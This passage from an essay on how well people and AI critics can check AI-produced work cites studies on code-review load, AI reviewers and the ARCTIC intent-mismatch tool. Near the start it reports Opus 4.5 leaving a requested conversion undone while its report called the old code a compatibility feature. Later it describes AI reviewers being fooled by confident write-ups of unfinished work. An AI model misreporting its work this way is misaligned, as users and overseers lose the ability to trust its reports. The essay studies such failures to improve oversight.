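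In one case the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could pause and switch between jobs. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's report listed the old versions as a compatibility feature. When the author asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

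The post mostly describes one researcher's experience, with some impressions from others, and gives few rates. The author says the tasks were unusually hard and often ran for a long time without supervision, and that people who work closely with a model on typical programming will see far less of this behaviour. Some of the failures may come from lack of ability. He gave about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar problems were very likely to persist on work that experts find hard to judge. The account plausibly describes how f can rise when work is hard to check, but doesn't estimate how often it does.

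Economics offers a reason to discount such reports, whatever their cause. According to *Data Governance*, a buyer learns nothing from a dataset description that any seller could write at the same cost, but learns a great deal from one if an auditor will expose false claims. An agent can produce a checklist with every item ticked whether or not it did the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* points out that the user's alternative is to inspect the record of what the agent did, which takes much longer.

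### When the work arrives faster than people can read it

As work gets faster to produce, there is less time to check each piece. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

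The volume of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Combining those figures shows that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number without one quadrupled. Each reviewer seems to have done as much careful reading as before and approved the rest with little scrutiny. Since the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment needed longer to catch a fault than to miss it, f should rise under these conditions.

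Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They warn that reversals miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. Reversals are an even weaker sign of misread intent, because a feature that works but isn't quite what anyone wanted can stay in a product for years.

### What AI critics add

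Christiano proposes that if people lack the time to find flaws, a model might find them and leave people only the easier job of confirming them.

Assistance does not reliably help people judge AI answers, even on questions with definite answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, and let them discuss each one with the model. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with the model's guidance on what to look for. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, plain-English explanations also did not help overall, and incomplete explanations raised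 confidence while accuracy stayed the same or fell.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. They expect that advantage to shrink as models improve. It surely will for facts, but a more capable model still has to be told what a user prefers.

AI reviewers find real faults. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals and judged 82 percent of the points raised only by AI reviewers correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would.

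AI work can also be correct but unimportant. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave its reviewers and authors AI reviews to read alongside the human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 54 percent of those surveyed found the AI reviews useful, but 49 percent said they overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said they had changed their view of a paper.

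*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in comments on code at Meta. Best practices and standards accounted for 31 percent of the AI reviewer's comments, but only 7 percent of the human reviewers' comments that led colleagues to change their code. Security accounted for 2 percent of the AI reviewer's comments and 19 percent of those human comments.

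Their own system, ARCTIC, goes further than most critics because it looks for misread intent as well as bugs. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the developer's conversation with the coding agent, along with any plans and linked documents, and infers what the developer wanted. It does not see the code.
2. A model describes in plain English what the code change does, without seeing the conversation.
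3. A model compares the two and scores the mismatch from 0 to 100.

Developers approved 101 of the 112 inferred intents they rated. On a test set of 118 changes, ARCTIC was good at recognising a close match or a complete departure from the request, but it put only 35 percent of the moderate mismatches in the right category. A user would need the most help with these, since a complete departure is hard to miss.

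Developers who saw the score reduced it by 5.8 points more from one version to the next than developers who did not. The effect is small, and the developers who saw the score had chosen to use the new interface, so they may already have been more careful. ARCTIC also measured the outcome, so some of the gain may come from developers tailoring their changes to its scoring. Meta traced no defects to changes that their own authors approved with ARCTIC's help, but developers reversed 0.33 percent of those changes, compared with 0.17 percent of ordinary ones.

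AI reviewers can also be fooled. In Redwood Research's account, a second copy of the model caught many problems, but it sometimes accepted unfinished work as complete because the write-up was confident. Reviewers did better when told exactly what kind of cheating to look for, which again requires someone to know in advance what that is.

### Wishes the critic never heard about

ARCTIC can find departures from intent because developers talk to their agents at length, and these conversations record much of what they want. However, it can only infer intent from what is in the conversation. The test set has the same limit because a researcher derived its "true" intents from the same kind of records, so a wish that the developer never typed could not count as a miss.

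Suppose a user asks for a speech for their mother's retirement party and doesn't mention that she hates jokes about her age. The user reads the speech quickly, laughs and approves it, even though it contains two of these jokes. A critic that has the request and the speech can check the names, length and grammar, and will report no problems. The user would have seen the problem at once if anyone had pointed out the jokes, but the critic had no reason to mention them because the request didn't say she hates them.

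Suppose 20 percent of attempts are right (p = 0.2) and the user would accept 30 percent of the wrong ones (f = 0.3). Suppose also that half of those accepted wrong attempts contradict the written request, while the other half violate only requirements the user left unstated. A critic that catches all of the first half and none of the second cuts f to 0.15, which raises the share of approved work that is right from 45 to 63 percent. This is a large gain, but better reasoning about the request can't increase it, because the remaining errors don't contradict what the user wrote.

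A critic can help more if it describes the work's choices as well as its errors. Without knowing the mother, it can report that the speech jokes about her age, spends half its length on her first job and leaves out her years abroad. The user can then decide whether those choices are right. *Babysitting AI Agents* proposes a similar step before the work begins, with the agent previewing its plan so that the user can correct its reading of the task. *ExCritique* (2026), a visual tool for reviewing AI-written explanations, helped people find more problematic ones than a baseline tool did, which suggests that better review tools can help people apply their own judgement.

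But even a short speech contains hundreds of choices, and a list of them all would take longer to read than the speech. The critic has to pick a few, and without other information it will pick the ones most people would care about. That works well for a user with common tastes, but if the user's mother has an unusual dislike, the list will probably omit it.
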